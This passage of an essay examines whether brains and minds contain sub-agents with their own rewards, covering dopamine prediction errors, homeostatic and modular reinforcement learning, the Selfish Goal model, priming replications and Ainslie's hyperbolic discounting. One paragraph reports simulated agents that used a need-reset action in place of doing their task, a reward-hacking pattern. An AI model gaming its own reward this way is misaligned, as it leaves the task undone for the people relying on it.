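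Lee proposes that all the neurons share one reward, but that each computes a prediction error for the features of the situation that reach it. If two neurons share a reward of 1, each receives 0.5. If their features had predicted 0.3 and 0.5, their errors are 0.2 and 0, which add up to the ordinary prediction error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Consistent with this, neurons that responded to towers on one side responded more strongly when that side already had more towers and another one therefore made a reward more likely.

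*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a dopamine signal specific to visual features. This fits Lee's model, although the visual information may have arrived by another route. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* that dopamine neurons in rats fired more both when a reward grew larger and when its flavour changed.

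*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites the variety among dopamine neurons as a challenge to the idea that the brain learns from a single number. This variety shows that the brain doesn't broadcast one identical signal everywhere. But in Lee's model every neuron still helps to predict the same reward, so none of them gives a part of the brain its own goal. That would require a signal that responds to the relief of one need and trains only the circuits that serve that need. The late responses to water that Grove reported come closest to this.

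### Reward as relief from a need

The learning rule described earlier takes the reward r as given. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is an attempt to derive r from the needs of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as a fall in drive, and drive as the body's distance from its ideal state:

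D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

H is the current state of the body, made up of the levels hᵢ of things such as water and glucose. Each has an ideal level hᵢ*, called its set point, and n and m are constants. When n and m both equal 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance between the current state and the set points (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*).

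Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its drive is √(16 + 9) = 5. A drink that restores all the water lowers the drive to 3, so the reward is 2. If the animal were not hungry, the same drink would lower its drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. Hunger therefore makes water less rewarding in this model, and Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of similar competition in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. Drinking past the set point raises the drive again, so it is punishing.

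Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal state over time, as long as it gives less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way cancel out and the total reward depends only on where the body starts and finishes, so an animal could make up for a week of starvation with one meal.

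An animal has to judge food before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates the food's effect on its body from taste and smell, which would explain why animals like saccharin, a sweetener that relieves no hunger. They model overeating by adding a bonus to the reward for very palatable food. The simulated eater then settles above its set point. An appetite can therefore work against the body without any part of the mind intending it, because the reward is larger than the food's effect on the body justifies.

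Artificial agents rewarded for relieving needs can fail to learn a task if they can reset those needs directly. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and also rewarded them for relieving three needs that grew over time, for instance by seeing new views or picking things up. When agents had an extra action that set all their needs to zero, only 2 of 80 runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

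An agent could earn more reward by using the reset once or twice and then reaching the goal than by giving up. Each need began at 0.5, and drive, the sum of their squares, began at 0.75. Relief is a fall in drive, so an agent's total relief in an episode could not exceed 0.75, however often it used the reset. Yet the agents ended up acting almost at random. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, they went back to doing the task in every run. So when a learner with its own reward behaves badly, we can't assume that the behaviour is the best way to get that reward, let alone that the learner is aiming at it.

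### One learner for each need

The homeostatic formula combines all needs into a single number, so a brain that learned from it would have only one reward signal. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) instead gave each need its own learner.

Their simulated animal lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. At each step it saw how much of every resource lay in the 3 × 3 patch of squares around it, and the current levels of its four internal needs. It could move north, south, east or west. Moving to a square raised each internal level by the amount of the matching resource there, while all four levels fell by 0.004 per step. The levels began at 0.5 and had set points of 5. The animal had a single life of 30,000 steps and had to learn during it. Staying beside one resource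 would let the other three levels run down.

The researchers compared a single neural network, which learned from the fall in combined drive, with four smaller networks that had about the same number of adjustable connections in total. Each of the four received the same information as the single network, but its reward depended on only one need.

For every possible move, each network estimated a Q-value, the expected discounted reward from making that move and then choosing whatever was best for that network's need. The modular animal added up the four Q-values for each move and took the move with the highest total, apart from occasional random moves. For example, suppose there are only two needs. The thirst network gives north 0.9 and east 0.5, while the hunger network gives north 0.1 and east 0.7. North totals 1.0 and east 1.2, so the animal goes east, even though north is better for thirst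 alone.

Such compromises were useful. A lone learner that always takes the move it rates highest may never find a better one, so programmers usually make it act at random for a while. The single network needed a carefully chosen random period, but the modular animal did at least as well as the best single networks with an initial random period of only one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because each learner also learns from moves driven by the others' needs, so when hunger takes the animal east, the thirst learner finds out what is there.

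Halfway through the animal's life, the team also fixed one of its internal levels at 20, far above any it had experienced before. Across 50 runs of each design, the modular animal kept its other three needs steady, while the single network's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

Some of that difference may come from the drive formula rather than from having one learner. The researchers set n = 4 and m = 2, so a need stuck 15 units from its set point contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the square root. If one other need is one unit short and the rest are satisfied, restoring it lowers the drive from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002. Without the stuck need, the reward would be 1. The single network therefore lost almost all its incentive to look after the other three needs, while each separate learner kept its usual reward. A fairer comparison would have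 used a single learner whose reward was the sum of the four separate drives.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same four researchers, extended the comparison to various environments. The modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better when their environment changed. They also kept their needs in better balance as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes these advantages to exploration and more efficient internal representations, and suggests that similar principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

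A simulation can show that a design works and has advantages that natural selection might have favoured, but not that the brain uses it. A single learner with a better method of exploring, or a different drive formula, might match the modular design's performance, and animals may have solved the problem in some other way. The modular design also predicts that circuits for food and water learn from separate errors, which fits Grove's results on digestion better than it fits the overlapping responses that Mamaligas found. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* uses modular learning to model what people do in natural settings, partly because a standard learner's computation grows exponentially with the number of things it must track. Behaviour can offer only indirect support, because a model that describes people's choices well may still divide up the work differently from their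 brains.

If brains worked this way, each learner would pass the signal test. It would also have an end of its own in a modest sense, since it favours whatever relieves its need. But nothing in the design rewards a learner for growing stronger or for having its preferred action chosen more often. Exaggerated Q-values would give a thirst learner more influence on the total, yet whenever a move brought less relief than predicted, the prediction error would lower the exaggerated value.

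An older design comes closer to a struggle for control. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1997) modelled the mind as a collection of competing selfish behaviours. Each learns how much it loses when another behaviour controls the body, and the one with the most to lose takes control. This resembles the internal marketplace that the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes. The behaviours do adjust their bids for influence, but they still compete for the sake of their own rewards, and a behaviour that loses nothing when another is in charge stops competing.

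### Hedonistic neurons and synapses

Some theorists have applied the same idea to single cells. Harry Klopf, a researcher for the US Air Force, proposed in the 1970s that each neuron is a hedonist, for which excitation is reward and inhibition is punishment. If a neuron fires and excitation follows, the excitatory connections that helped make it fire become stronger. If inhibition follows, the inhibitory connections that were active become stronger, which makes the neuron less likely to fire in similar circumstances.

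Klopf's neuron literally has its own learning signal, because its reward is whatever input reaches it. Two such neurons that excited each other could strengthen the loop between them whether or not this helped the animal. This would be a kind of inflexible self-reinforcement. If another arrangement offered more excitation, the neurons could move toward it only after they happened to fire in the right way and the excitation followed.

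A synapse, the junction between two neurons, often fails to release its chemical messenger when a signal arrives. In 2003, Sebastian Seung proposed that the brain uses this unreliability for trial and error, an idea he called the hedonistic synapse. In his model, if reward follows a release, the synapse becomes more likely to release next time, and if reward follows a failure, it becomes more likely to fail.

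Suppose a synapse releases neurotransmitter with probability p = 0.2. In Seung's rule, a rewarded release raises p in proportion to 1 − p, or 0.8, and a rewarded failure to release lowers it in proportion to p, or 0.2. If the reward comes regardless of what the synapse does, the average change is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The synapse therefore changes consistently only when its behaviour affects reward. Seung showed that a whole network of such synapses tends to adjust itself toward more reward.

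But all the synapses in Seung's model learn from the same global reward signal. They are hedonistic only in the sense that reward changes them. This version has fared better than Klopf's proposal that each neuron treats its own excitation as a reward, which has not become a standard account of learning. Klopf's work did influence Sutton and Barto, who kept his idea that a connection carries a brief trace of its recent activity, on which a later reward can act. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found experimental evidence for such a trace in the mouse striatum, where dopamine enlarged recently active connections only if it arrived within about two seconds.

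### One rating for every thought

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, thinks that a single reward function trains all of our thinking. He divides the brain into a large part that learns during life, which includes the cortex, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that evolution has largely fixed. The learning part produces a thought, such as eating a carrot from the fridge. The fixed part rates the thought according to the body's current needs, and dopamine makes highly rated thoughts more likely to return.

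Many circuits contribute to the rating, so Byrnes can accept that hunger, thirst and the need for company all motivate us. He also allows separate teaching signals for specific predictions, such as whether a thought will lead to a salty taste. These predictions feed into the rating but do not select actions. On this view, inner conflict can arise because the thought of eating cake and the thought of having eaten it get different ratings, so it does not require parts with their own rewards.

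The idea that the brain learns from one reward signal is simple, and it fits the finding that food and water cues activate many of the same dopamine neurons. It can't explain all behaviour, since Greenstreet's mice learned partly from a signal that did not track reward. The clearest evidence against it would be a circuit that selects actions and learns only from the relief of one need. Nobody has yet shown that the neurons Grove studied belong to such a circuit.

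### Rats that suddenly want salt

Byrnes developed part of his account to explain an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013. They repeatedly showed rats a lever and then squirted an extremely salty solution into the rats' mouths. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, which had never happened to them before, and showed them the lever again without any salt. The rats went straight to it and nibbled it, much as they did with a lever that had always come before sugar.

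The simple learning rule predicts the opposite. Every past encounter had lowered the lever's value, and the rats had never tasted salt while they needed it, so no prediction error could have raised that value. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* points out that, in salt appetite in general, the change occurs even in animals that have had no chance to relearn the value of salt.

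Defining reward as relief explains why the value of salt reverses when a rat is short of sodium. Suppose a squirt of salt raises sodium by 3 units. For a rat at its set point, this increases the drive from 0 to 3, a reward of −3. For a rat 4 units short, it lowers the drive from 4 to 1, a reward of +3. But a model-free learner would still have to taste salt while depleted to learn its new value. The rat must have remembered that the lever signalled salt and worked out, or at least sensed, what salt would now be worth.

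The rat may have used a model of the world, as moderately trained rats seem to do in the devaluation test. Berridge and others prefer to explain the result by incentive salience, the motivational pull of a cue. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the body's state when the animal meets the cue. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* expresses the idea mathematically and tests it on salt appetite. The bodily state must do more than multiply the stored value, because a negative value multiplied by any positive number is still negative. Byrnes proposes that the rat's brain had learned to predict the taste of salt from the lever, and that the fixed part of the brain then rated that prediction according to the body's new need.

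Salt may be a special case because evolution has given many animals an inborn appetite for sodium, and an animal might not be able to revalue a cue for money or praise in the same way. Salt appetite may also depend less on the dopamine system than other appetites do. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that sodium balance changed how dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt. However, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, left salt appetite intact, although it did affect how much water the animals drank. The needs for salt and water thus seem to affect behaviour through partly different pathways, even if both influence the same dopamine neurons.

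The rats met the route test for an agent because they changed course before any new reinforcement. But they were pursuing salt, and an appetite for salt goes away once it is satisfied.

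## Do goals and interests within one person compete for control?

In the same hour, a person may want to finish a report, eat a second slice of cake and lose weight. These wants are more flexible than habits, since someone who wants cake and finds the bakery shut will look for another shop. If the mind contains sub-agents, they might well be among such wants. Two theories hold that wants compete for control of a person without a central self to decide between them. The social psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh describe goals that promote their own completion, and Ainslie describes interests that compete for reward. Neither theory shows that a goal or interest acts to keep itself strong, although Ainslie's account of personal rules comes close.

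### The Selfish Goal model

Huang and Bargh set out their model in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). A goal, in their sense, represents an end state, such as having eaten or having won. Once active, it steers the person toward that end state, whether or not this is good for the person overall. The model has four principles:

- Automaticity: a goal can guide behaviour without the person's awareness or control.
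- Reconfiguration: the most active goal shapes what the person notices and thinks about, in ways that help to complete it.
- Similarity: conscious and unconscious goals work in much the same way.
- Inconsistency: different goals take control at different times, so a person's behaviour can look contradictory over a longer period.

On this view, when a dieter orders cake, the goal of eating something sweet has displaced the goal of losing weight. Each goal produces consistent, sensible behaviour while it controls what the person does.

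This use of "selfish" comes from Richard Dawkins, who argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that natural selection favours genes that get themselves copied, even at the expense of the animals that carry them. By analogy, Huang and Bargh write that goals influence a person *as if* the goals were interested only in their own completion, without claiming that goals literally have interests.

Neuberg and Schaller, in *The Selfish Goal Meets the Selfish Gene*, think the connection between selfish goals and selfish genes is more than an analogy. The motives to eat, avoid disease, find a mate and stay safe evolved because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. These problems call for different behaviour, so an active motive has to favour some kinds of attention and suppress others. They cite findings that people worried about disease look more at disfigured faces and become more attracted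 to conformists, perhaps because many customs once protected against infection. This would explain the reconfiguration principle. But it would make goals a means of passing on genes, and Neuberg and Schaller accept that many goals, such as writing their own commentary, have no obvious link to reproduction.

### The priming experiments

Much of the evidence for automatic goals came from priming, in which researchers expose people to a word or picture and test whether it affects what they do next. In 2001, Bargh and colleagues gave 78 people a word-search puzzle. For some, the hidden words included "win", "compete" and "succeed", and for others they were neutral words such as "carpet" and "river". The people who had searched for achievement words found more words in later puzzles. A second experiment suggested that the effect grew over a five-minute delay. Bargh's team concluded that the words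 had activated a goal to perform well.

Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated both experiments and kept the experimenters from knowing who had seen which words. In the first, with 98 people in the analysis, those primed with achievement words found an average of 17.8 words out of 30, against 19.4 for the others. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the predicted effect. The second, with 66 people, included the five-minute delay and also found no effect. *The automated will*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2001 study.

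Reviews that pool many experiments are more favourable. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, in *On Priming Action*, combined 133 studies and found that words connected with an action or goal shifted behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found a similar average effect (d = 0.37) across 351 studies, and it remained positive after several corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

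A pooled average can still mislead if the experiments behind it were small and researchers published mainly the successes. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that only three of the 224 reports in Dai's review were preregistered, and puts the average effect in preregistered studies at about 0.02. It adds that participants could see the prime in 84% of cases, which makes the results weak evidence for unconscious influence. Research on money priming shows the same pattern. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) cites a review in which 62% of standard experiments had positive results, compared with 11% of preregistered ones.

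In one workplace experiment, call-centre staff shown a photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30% more money. A review by Xiao Chen, Gary Latham and colleagues put the average effect size in such field studies at 0.68. Shanks and Vadillo point out that this is twice the average effect of giving people explicit goals (0.34), which would be surprising if the photograph works only by activating a goal. Their own analysis of 13 field studies, with 683 participants in total, found signs of publication bias and low statistical power.

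Chen's team replied in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* that most of these experiments, unlike much other priming research, tested an established theory of goal setting. But Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026) argues that only one group of researchers gets positive results for achievement priming. Goal priming provides little reliable support for the automaticity principle until other laboratories get the effect in large preregistered studies.

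This does only limited damage to the rest of the model, because goals that people adopt deliberately do affect behaviour and can conflict. But even a successful priming experiment of this kind would be weak evidence that goals are selfish. Participants who find more words are doing what the experimenter asked, so the supposed goal is not working against them.

### What does a goal gain by being pursued?

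The philosopher David Spurrett questioned whether it is useful to call goals selfish in *Cui bono?* (2013), a commentary on Huang and Bargh's model posted on his blog, Common Currencies. We can call genes selfish because we know that success for a gene means making more copies of itself. Huang and Bargh say little about goals making copies of themselves. If success for a goal instead means satisfying the person, the goal is just one of the person's preferences, and calling it selfish adds nothing.

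Completion is not a good equivalent of copying, because a completed goal usually stops operating. Someone who has posted a letter no longer has the goal of posting it. In *The conscious roots of selfless, unconscious goals*, Moskowitz and Balcetis (2014) call unconscious goals selfless because pursuing them leads to their end. They also trace these goals to conscious choices that people made for their own well-being.

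Completing a goal may make a person more likely to pursue it again, as when someone who enjoys finishing a crossword starts another the next day, but this is ordinary reinforcement.

Goals do much better than habits on the route test. A hungry person who finds the kitchen locked goes to a shop, and if the shop is shut, may ring a friend. These actions have little in common except that each could lead to food, so they meet Bennett's condition for attributing a want. But they are aimed at food, rather than at strengthening the goal. A goal that pursued its own strengthening would put off completion or get the person to adopt it again, and Huang and Bargh offer no evidence of either.

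Spurrett also asked how selfish goals gain control of behaviour. A person can do only a few things at once, so every goal competes with other uses of the same limbs and attention. The options differ in money, food, status, effort, risk and delay, and choosing well among them means trading these off, perhaps on the common scale discussed earlier. Huang and Bargh barely mention rewards or costs. Ainslie (2014), in *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward*, similarly objects that they say a person's surroundings activate goals but do not explain why one feature of the surroundings prevails when two activate conflicting goals.

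Goals can conflict without being selfish. Spurrett gives the example that nobody can rest and work at the same time, however harmonious their desires.

The competition may also be more orderly than in the model. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed in 1986 that familiar routines compete automatically, but that a supervisory system strengthens some and weakens others when a task is new or dangerous, or when a person has to resist a strong temptation. Personality may also create order, but more slowly. According to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people gradually integrate goals they adopt into a stable set of values. A runner who trains because she values her health can give up a training target that is injuring her knee. People also pursue several goals at once, for instance by cycling to work to save money and get fit.

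These are good reasons to doubt that the most active goal simply takes over. But goals still compete, since dieters with settled values and an intact ability to supervise their own behavior still order cake. A supervisor also needs some basis for deciding when to step in, which raises the regress that Eder and Dignath found in theories of habit. Ainslie tries to avoid the regress by explaining self-control as a product of the competition itself.

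### Why people change their minds as a reward gets close

Ainslie defines an interest as the set of behaviours and thoughts based on one source of reward. By "reward" he means anything that reinforces, whether or not it is pleasant. An interest in getting drunk, for example, might include buying whisky, ringing a drinking companion and thinking of reasons to celebrate. On his website, Picoeconomics, he describes a person as a population of interests, with no separate self to choose among them.

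Interests can last only if each wins some of the time. If one option were always more rewarding than another, the person would settle on it and the weaker interest would die out. Ainslie argues that both survive because the value of a reward depends on its delay in an unusual way. In Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, the formula is

V = V₀/(1 + kD)

where V₀ is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay and k measures impatience. The graph of this function is a hyperbola, so psychologists call the pattern hyperbolic discounting.

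Suppose that k = 1, with delay in days, and that someone can have either 50 on one day or 100 three days later. When the 50 is ten days off, it is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so the person prefers to wait for the 100. When the 50 is due immediately, it is worth 50 and the 100 is worth only 100/4 = 25, so the person prefers the 50. The preference switches two days before the 50 is due, when each is worth about 16.7, even though the person has learned nothing new.

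A bank instead discounts exponentially, reducing value by the same percentage for each day of delay, so that V = V₀δᴰ, where δ is a number below 1. A reward that is twice as large but comes three days later is then worth 2δ³ times as much as the smaller one, however far away the pair is. This ratio is about 1.46 if δ = 0.9, so the person always waits, and about 0.69 if δ = 0.7, so the person never does. Exponential discounting can make someone very impatient, but it cannot make them plan to wait and then change their mind.

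The first experimental evidence for such reversals came from animals. Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein (1981) let pigeons choose between a small amount of food and a larger amount four seconds later. The birds chose the small amount when it was available immediately, but switched to the larger one as the experimenters increased the delay before the small amount to 12 seconds. Ainslie and Varda Haendel found a similar pattern in both patients with substance abuse problems and other adults. Most of those who preferred $50 to a later $100 changed their preference when both payments moved further into the future. Ainslie's *Pleasure and Aversion* (2009) also cites many experiments in which a hyperbola fitted people's and animals' choices better than an exponential curve.

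Some pigeons act in advance to prevent their own impulsive choices. In a 1974 experiment, Ainslie gave pigeons a key whose only effect was to stop a small, early reward from becoming available, and some of them learned to peck it. An exponential discounter would have no use for such a key, because it would never expect its preference to change.

### Other explanations for the reversals

Preference reversals might come from aroused appetite instead of a general rule about delay. The smell of cake can make us want it more, and we usually smell cake when it is close. Economists often model a special pull of the present by multiplying the value of every delayed reward by a constant, β, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. If β = 0.4 and we ignore the exponential part, an immediate 50 beats a delayed 100 (50 against 40), but the 100 wins when both are delayed (40 against 20). This model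 reproduces the reversal, but it implies that people switch only when the smaller reward is immediate. Ainslie cites a 2005 study by Leonard Green and colleagues in which people switched even though the smaller reward was always delayed.

Alternatively, people may compare the options by rules of thumb. The economist Ariel Rubinstein argued in 2003 that people ignore differences that look small. Ten days and thirteen days seem similar, so people compare the amounts, whereas "now" and "in three days" seem quite different. Ainslie replies on his website that framing effects of this general kind are small and do not reverse preferences.

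Uncertainty may be a more serious rival to delay as an explanation. In *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, Ross (2021) argues that Ainslie gives too much weight to delay. Animals seldom face choices that differ only in when they will eat, and much of what people learn is how to turn vague uncertainty into measurable risks.

Uncertainty can produce the same curve. Suppose a promised reward might fall through at a constant rate of λ per day. The chance that it survives D days is e^(−λD), which gives exponential discounting. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if people don't know the rate, and their beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is 1/(1 + kD), which is the hyperbola.

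However, such a person should not change their mind as the date approaches. If ten days pass and the offer still stands, they have evidence that the rate is low. With k = 1, their estimate should fall from 1 to 1/11 per day. The 100 due in three days is then worth 100/(1 + 3/11), or about 79, which is still more than the 50 due now. Uncertainty can therefore explain why people asked on a single day answer differently about near and distant pairs, but not why someone who planned to wait gives in.

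In many human experiments, people answer all the questions on one day, so the results cannot distinguish these cases. In a 2015 study, Yoram Halevy asked people about the same payments on separate occasions, and at least half made consistent choices. The pigeons' key pecking is harder to explain by uncertainty, because they had plenty of experience of the later food arriving. There is good evidence that preferences can reverse with time alone, but a reversal in a questionnaire is not enough to show that competing interests took turns in control.

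### Bargaining with one's future choices

Hyperbolic discounting also suggests a way for people to resist temptation. Suppose the 50 is due tomorrow and the 100 three days later. The 50 is worth 25 and the 100 is worth 20, so a person making a single choice takes the 50. Now suppose the person must make one decision covering this choice and three more like it, spaced ten days apart. Always taking the 50 is worth 25 + 4.2 + 2.3 + 1.6, or about 33.0. Always waiting is worth 20 + 6.7 + 4.0 + 2.9, or about 33.5, so the person now prefers to wait. With exponential discounting, combining the choices would make no difference, because every pair would favour the same option.

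Ainslie uses the term "bundling" for choosing a whole series of rewards at once. He and John Monterosso (2003) tested it on rats by offering a small amount of sugar water sooner or a larger amount later. The rats chose the larger amount more often when one choice fixed the next three deliveries than when they chose each time. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had found a similar effect in people two years earlier. Rats probably don't make resolutions, so the effect seems to come from how animals value a series of rewards and not to depend on human culture.

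Outside the laboratory, however, nothing forces a dieter to choose for the whole month at once. The daily choices are bundled only if the dieter treats today's choice as a test case. A dieter who eats cake today has reason to expect to eat it tomorrow, so a single slice puts all the later benefits of dieting at stake. Ainslie calls the result intertemporal bargaining and compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players are the same person at different times. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating once, but both do better if they keep cooperating.

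The bargain is fragile because the best plan, worth about 38.5, is to take the 50 this time and wait on every later occasion. The person therefore has an incentive to believe that today is an exception that will not count. A rule is more likely to last if it sets a clear limit that is hard to reinterpret. For example, "no cigarettes" leaves less room for argument than "fewer cigarettes".

This account explains willpower without a separate faculty of will, but the evidence for it is indirect. Ainslie cites experiments in which people chose the later, larger reward more often after researchers pointed out that their current choice might predict their future ones. Making the first choice binding for the whole series had a larger effect. Monterosso and colleagues gave players in a two-person game false reports that their partner had suddenly changed tactics. A report of one defection affected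 later play much more than a report of one act of cooperation. A single lapse might similarly damage trust in oneself more than a single success repairs it, but a game between strangers cannot show that people bargain with themselves.

Ainslie (2020), in *Willpower with and without effort*, defended the theory before a panel of commentators. He distinguished suppression, in which people resist a temptation from moment to moment, from resolve, in which they treat choices as test cases and which need not take effort. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction but think that resolve takes effort too. They suggest that what looks like effortless resolve, such as a long-time vegetarian passing the butcher's, is a habit built by earlier resolve.

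Other critics doubt that resisting temptation matters as much as Ainslie supposes. *Willpower is overrated* reports that studies of everyday life disagree about how often resistance works, with some finding that it succeeded less than half the time. This suggests that people who manage their lives well may do so more by avoiding temptation than by resisting it, though it is not a direct objection to bargaining, which Ainslie expects to fail often.

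### From compulsions to itches

Ainslie sorts unwelcome behaviour by how long the person prefers it. Compulsions can last for years. They arise when someone relies so heavily on personal rules that the rules crowd out harmless pleasures, as with a miser who cannot enjoy spending. Addictions involve preferences that last from minutes, for a forbidden cigarette, to weeks, for some binges. Itches last only seconds or minutes, and include tics, picking at the skin and eating one more salted nut when already full. (He extends the scale to pain and unwanted memories, which he thinks attract attention in even briefer bursts.)

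Nail-biting is one of his examples of an itch. Beforehand, the person would rather not bite, so they may trim the nail before they are next alone. Once the nail is within reach, biting becomes briefly attractive and then unsatisfying, and the cycle soon repeats. An itch differs from an addiction mainly in how quickly this cycle repeats, since a heavy drinker also sincerely wants to avoid the next drink at times.

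Interests with different time spans can support the same choice. The philosopher Jon Elster described a man who wants cream cake, wishes he did not because he is vain about his figure, and also wishes he were less vain. In Ainslie's reading, the man's appetite for cake can help him overcome his vanity, which is what he wants in the long term. Eating the cake may therefore be impulsive by one standard and wise by another. So a person's disapproval of a desire is not enough to identify a sub-agent, because the disapproval may come from a rigid rule that the person would be better off without.

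### Wanting without liking

Itches raise the question of why anyone repeats something they do not enjoy. Berridge distinguishes *wanting* a reward (the incentive salience he used to explain the salt-deprived rats) from *liking* it (the pleasure it gives). He measures liking in rats partly by their facial reactions to tastes. He and his colleagues found that different brain systems support the two, with dopamine contributing to wanting and small "hot spots" of opioid-sensitive cells to liking. Under some kinds of brain stimulation, rats will pursue a reward while showing signs of disgust at it.

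Berridge and Terry Robinson applied the distinction to addiction in 1993. They proposed that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive to drugs and to the cues associated with them. Someone may then feel a powerful urge at the sight of a pipe or a bar, even though the drug gives the same pleasure as before, or less.

Ainslie accepts that people want things they do not like but explains it by timing. An itch-like activity is rewarding for a small part of its duration, and the rest is unrewarding enough that a person choosing in advance would avoid the whole activity. He points to rats that pressed eagerly for brain stimulation but, after an interruption, would not cross the cage to start it again. In 2009 he predicted that wanting without liking would depend strongly on how soon the reward was available, and noted that nobody had tested this.

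The rats' reluctance to restart also fits Berridge's view, because stimulation might trigger wanting that fades when the stimulation stops. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter would have to vary the delay before the reward while keeping the cue the same. Berridge's theory currently has more direct support, since he can alter wanting and liking separately in the brain, whereas nobody has observed the brief bursts of reward that Ainslie proposes.

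Ainslie defines reward so broadly that any urge that keeps returning counts as rewarding. His explanation therefore also risks the circularity that threatened Thorndike's law of effect. Ainslie replies that experimenters can measure reward precisely and see its effects in brain scans. This is true of money and sugar water, but less so of whatever rewards a tic.

Wanting something without liking it doesn't require the urge to be a sub-agent that tries to make itself recur. A cue can trigger wanting because past drug use changed the brain's response to that cue, and a brief reward can sustain an itch because the reward comes quickly.

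### Addiction as a failed bargain

Ainslie describes addiction as a temporary preference, which everyone experiences, combined with the loss of the ability to prevent that preference from taking over. He compares the temptation to the itching of eczema, which nobody chooses, and taking the drug to the scratching, which is voluntary even though it does the damage. Heredity and past use may make the temptation very strong without removing choice. He cites a surgeon with Tourette's syndrome whose tics subsided while he operated as evidence that enough motivation can override even an urge that seems involuntary.

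The preventive bargain fails when a person has broken so many resolutions that they no longer believe new ones. Ainslie calls this a kind of bankruptcy. If I expect to be drinking again by Friday whatever I do tonight, abstaining tonight does little to protect my future sobriety. This would explain why Alcoholics Anonymous advises members to resolve to stay sober one day at a time, since a one-day promise is easier to believe than a lifelong one.

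Bargaining would also explain why a single drink can lead to a full relapse. In an experiment that Ainslie cites, researchers gave alcoholic volunteers either alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt craving, whether or not they had, while alcohol itself did not produce it. We would expect this if a lapse works partly by changing what people predict about themselves. But believing they have had a drink may also call up memories and expectations of drinking, which could cause craving without any bargain.

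Bargaining and sensitisation can both contribute to addiction. A drug may strengthen the urge through its effects on dopamine, while repeated failure weakens the person's reasons to resist. Ainslie accepts that drugs that reduce craving, such as buprenorphine for opioid addiction, can help.

### Does an interest pursue reward?

Ainslie's wording supports two readings of what interests are. On his website, he defines them as mental processes that people learn because the processes get a particular reward, which makes them products of selection. Elsewhere he calls them "reward-seeking processes" that take each other's existence into account and include tactics for forestalling their rivals, which makes them sound much more like a group of agents.

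The pigeons show that behavior can serve one interest against another without any planning. Pecking the key gets the bird the larger reward a little later, and at the time it pecks, the bird values that reward more than the smaller one. Reinforcement from the larger reward is enough to explain the pecking, even if the bird doesn't foresee its own weakness and its interest in the larger reward has no awareness of a rival. Ainslie compares long-range interests to tall plants, which capture sunlight before it reaches shorter ones.

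A smoker who plans to quit may throw away the cigarettes, avoid a friend who smokes and tell colleagues about the plan, all before any of these steps has brought a reward. This behavior passes the route test, but its flexibility comes from the person's ability to plan. We could say that the interest in health uses that ability, or simply that the person wants to be healthy and expects to be tempted. The two descriptions make the same predictions unless the interest can plan when the person as a whole would not.

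If interests are agents, they pursue reward rather than their own strength. Biting nails and chewing gum both relieve tension, so on Ainslie's definition they belong to the same interest, which loses nothing if gum replaces biting altogether. The briefest interests also have little reason to protect their future, because with steep discounting the next few seconds matter far more than next week. Ainslie says that short-range processes have no motive to interfere with longer-range ones beyond the present moment.

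Personal rules are the closest thing in his theory to a process that pursues its own strengthening. Someone may turn down a drink tonight largely because drinking would weaken their rule. They may still drink a toast at their daughter's wedding if they are convinced it does not count as a lapse, because the rule will be just as strong tomorrow. Ordinarily, though, they value the rule's strength as a means to health, money or an intact marriage.

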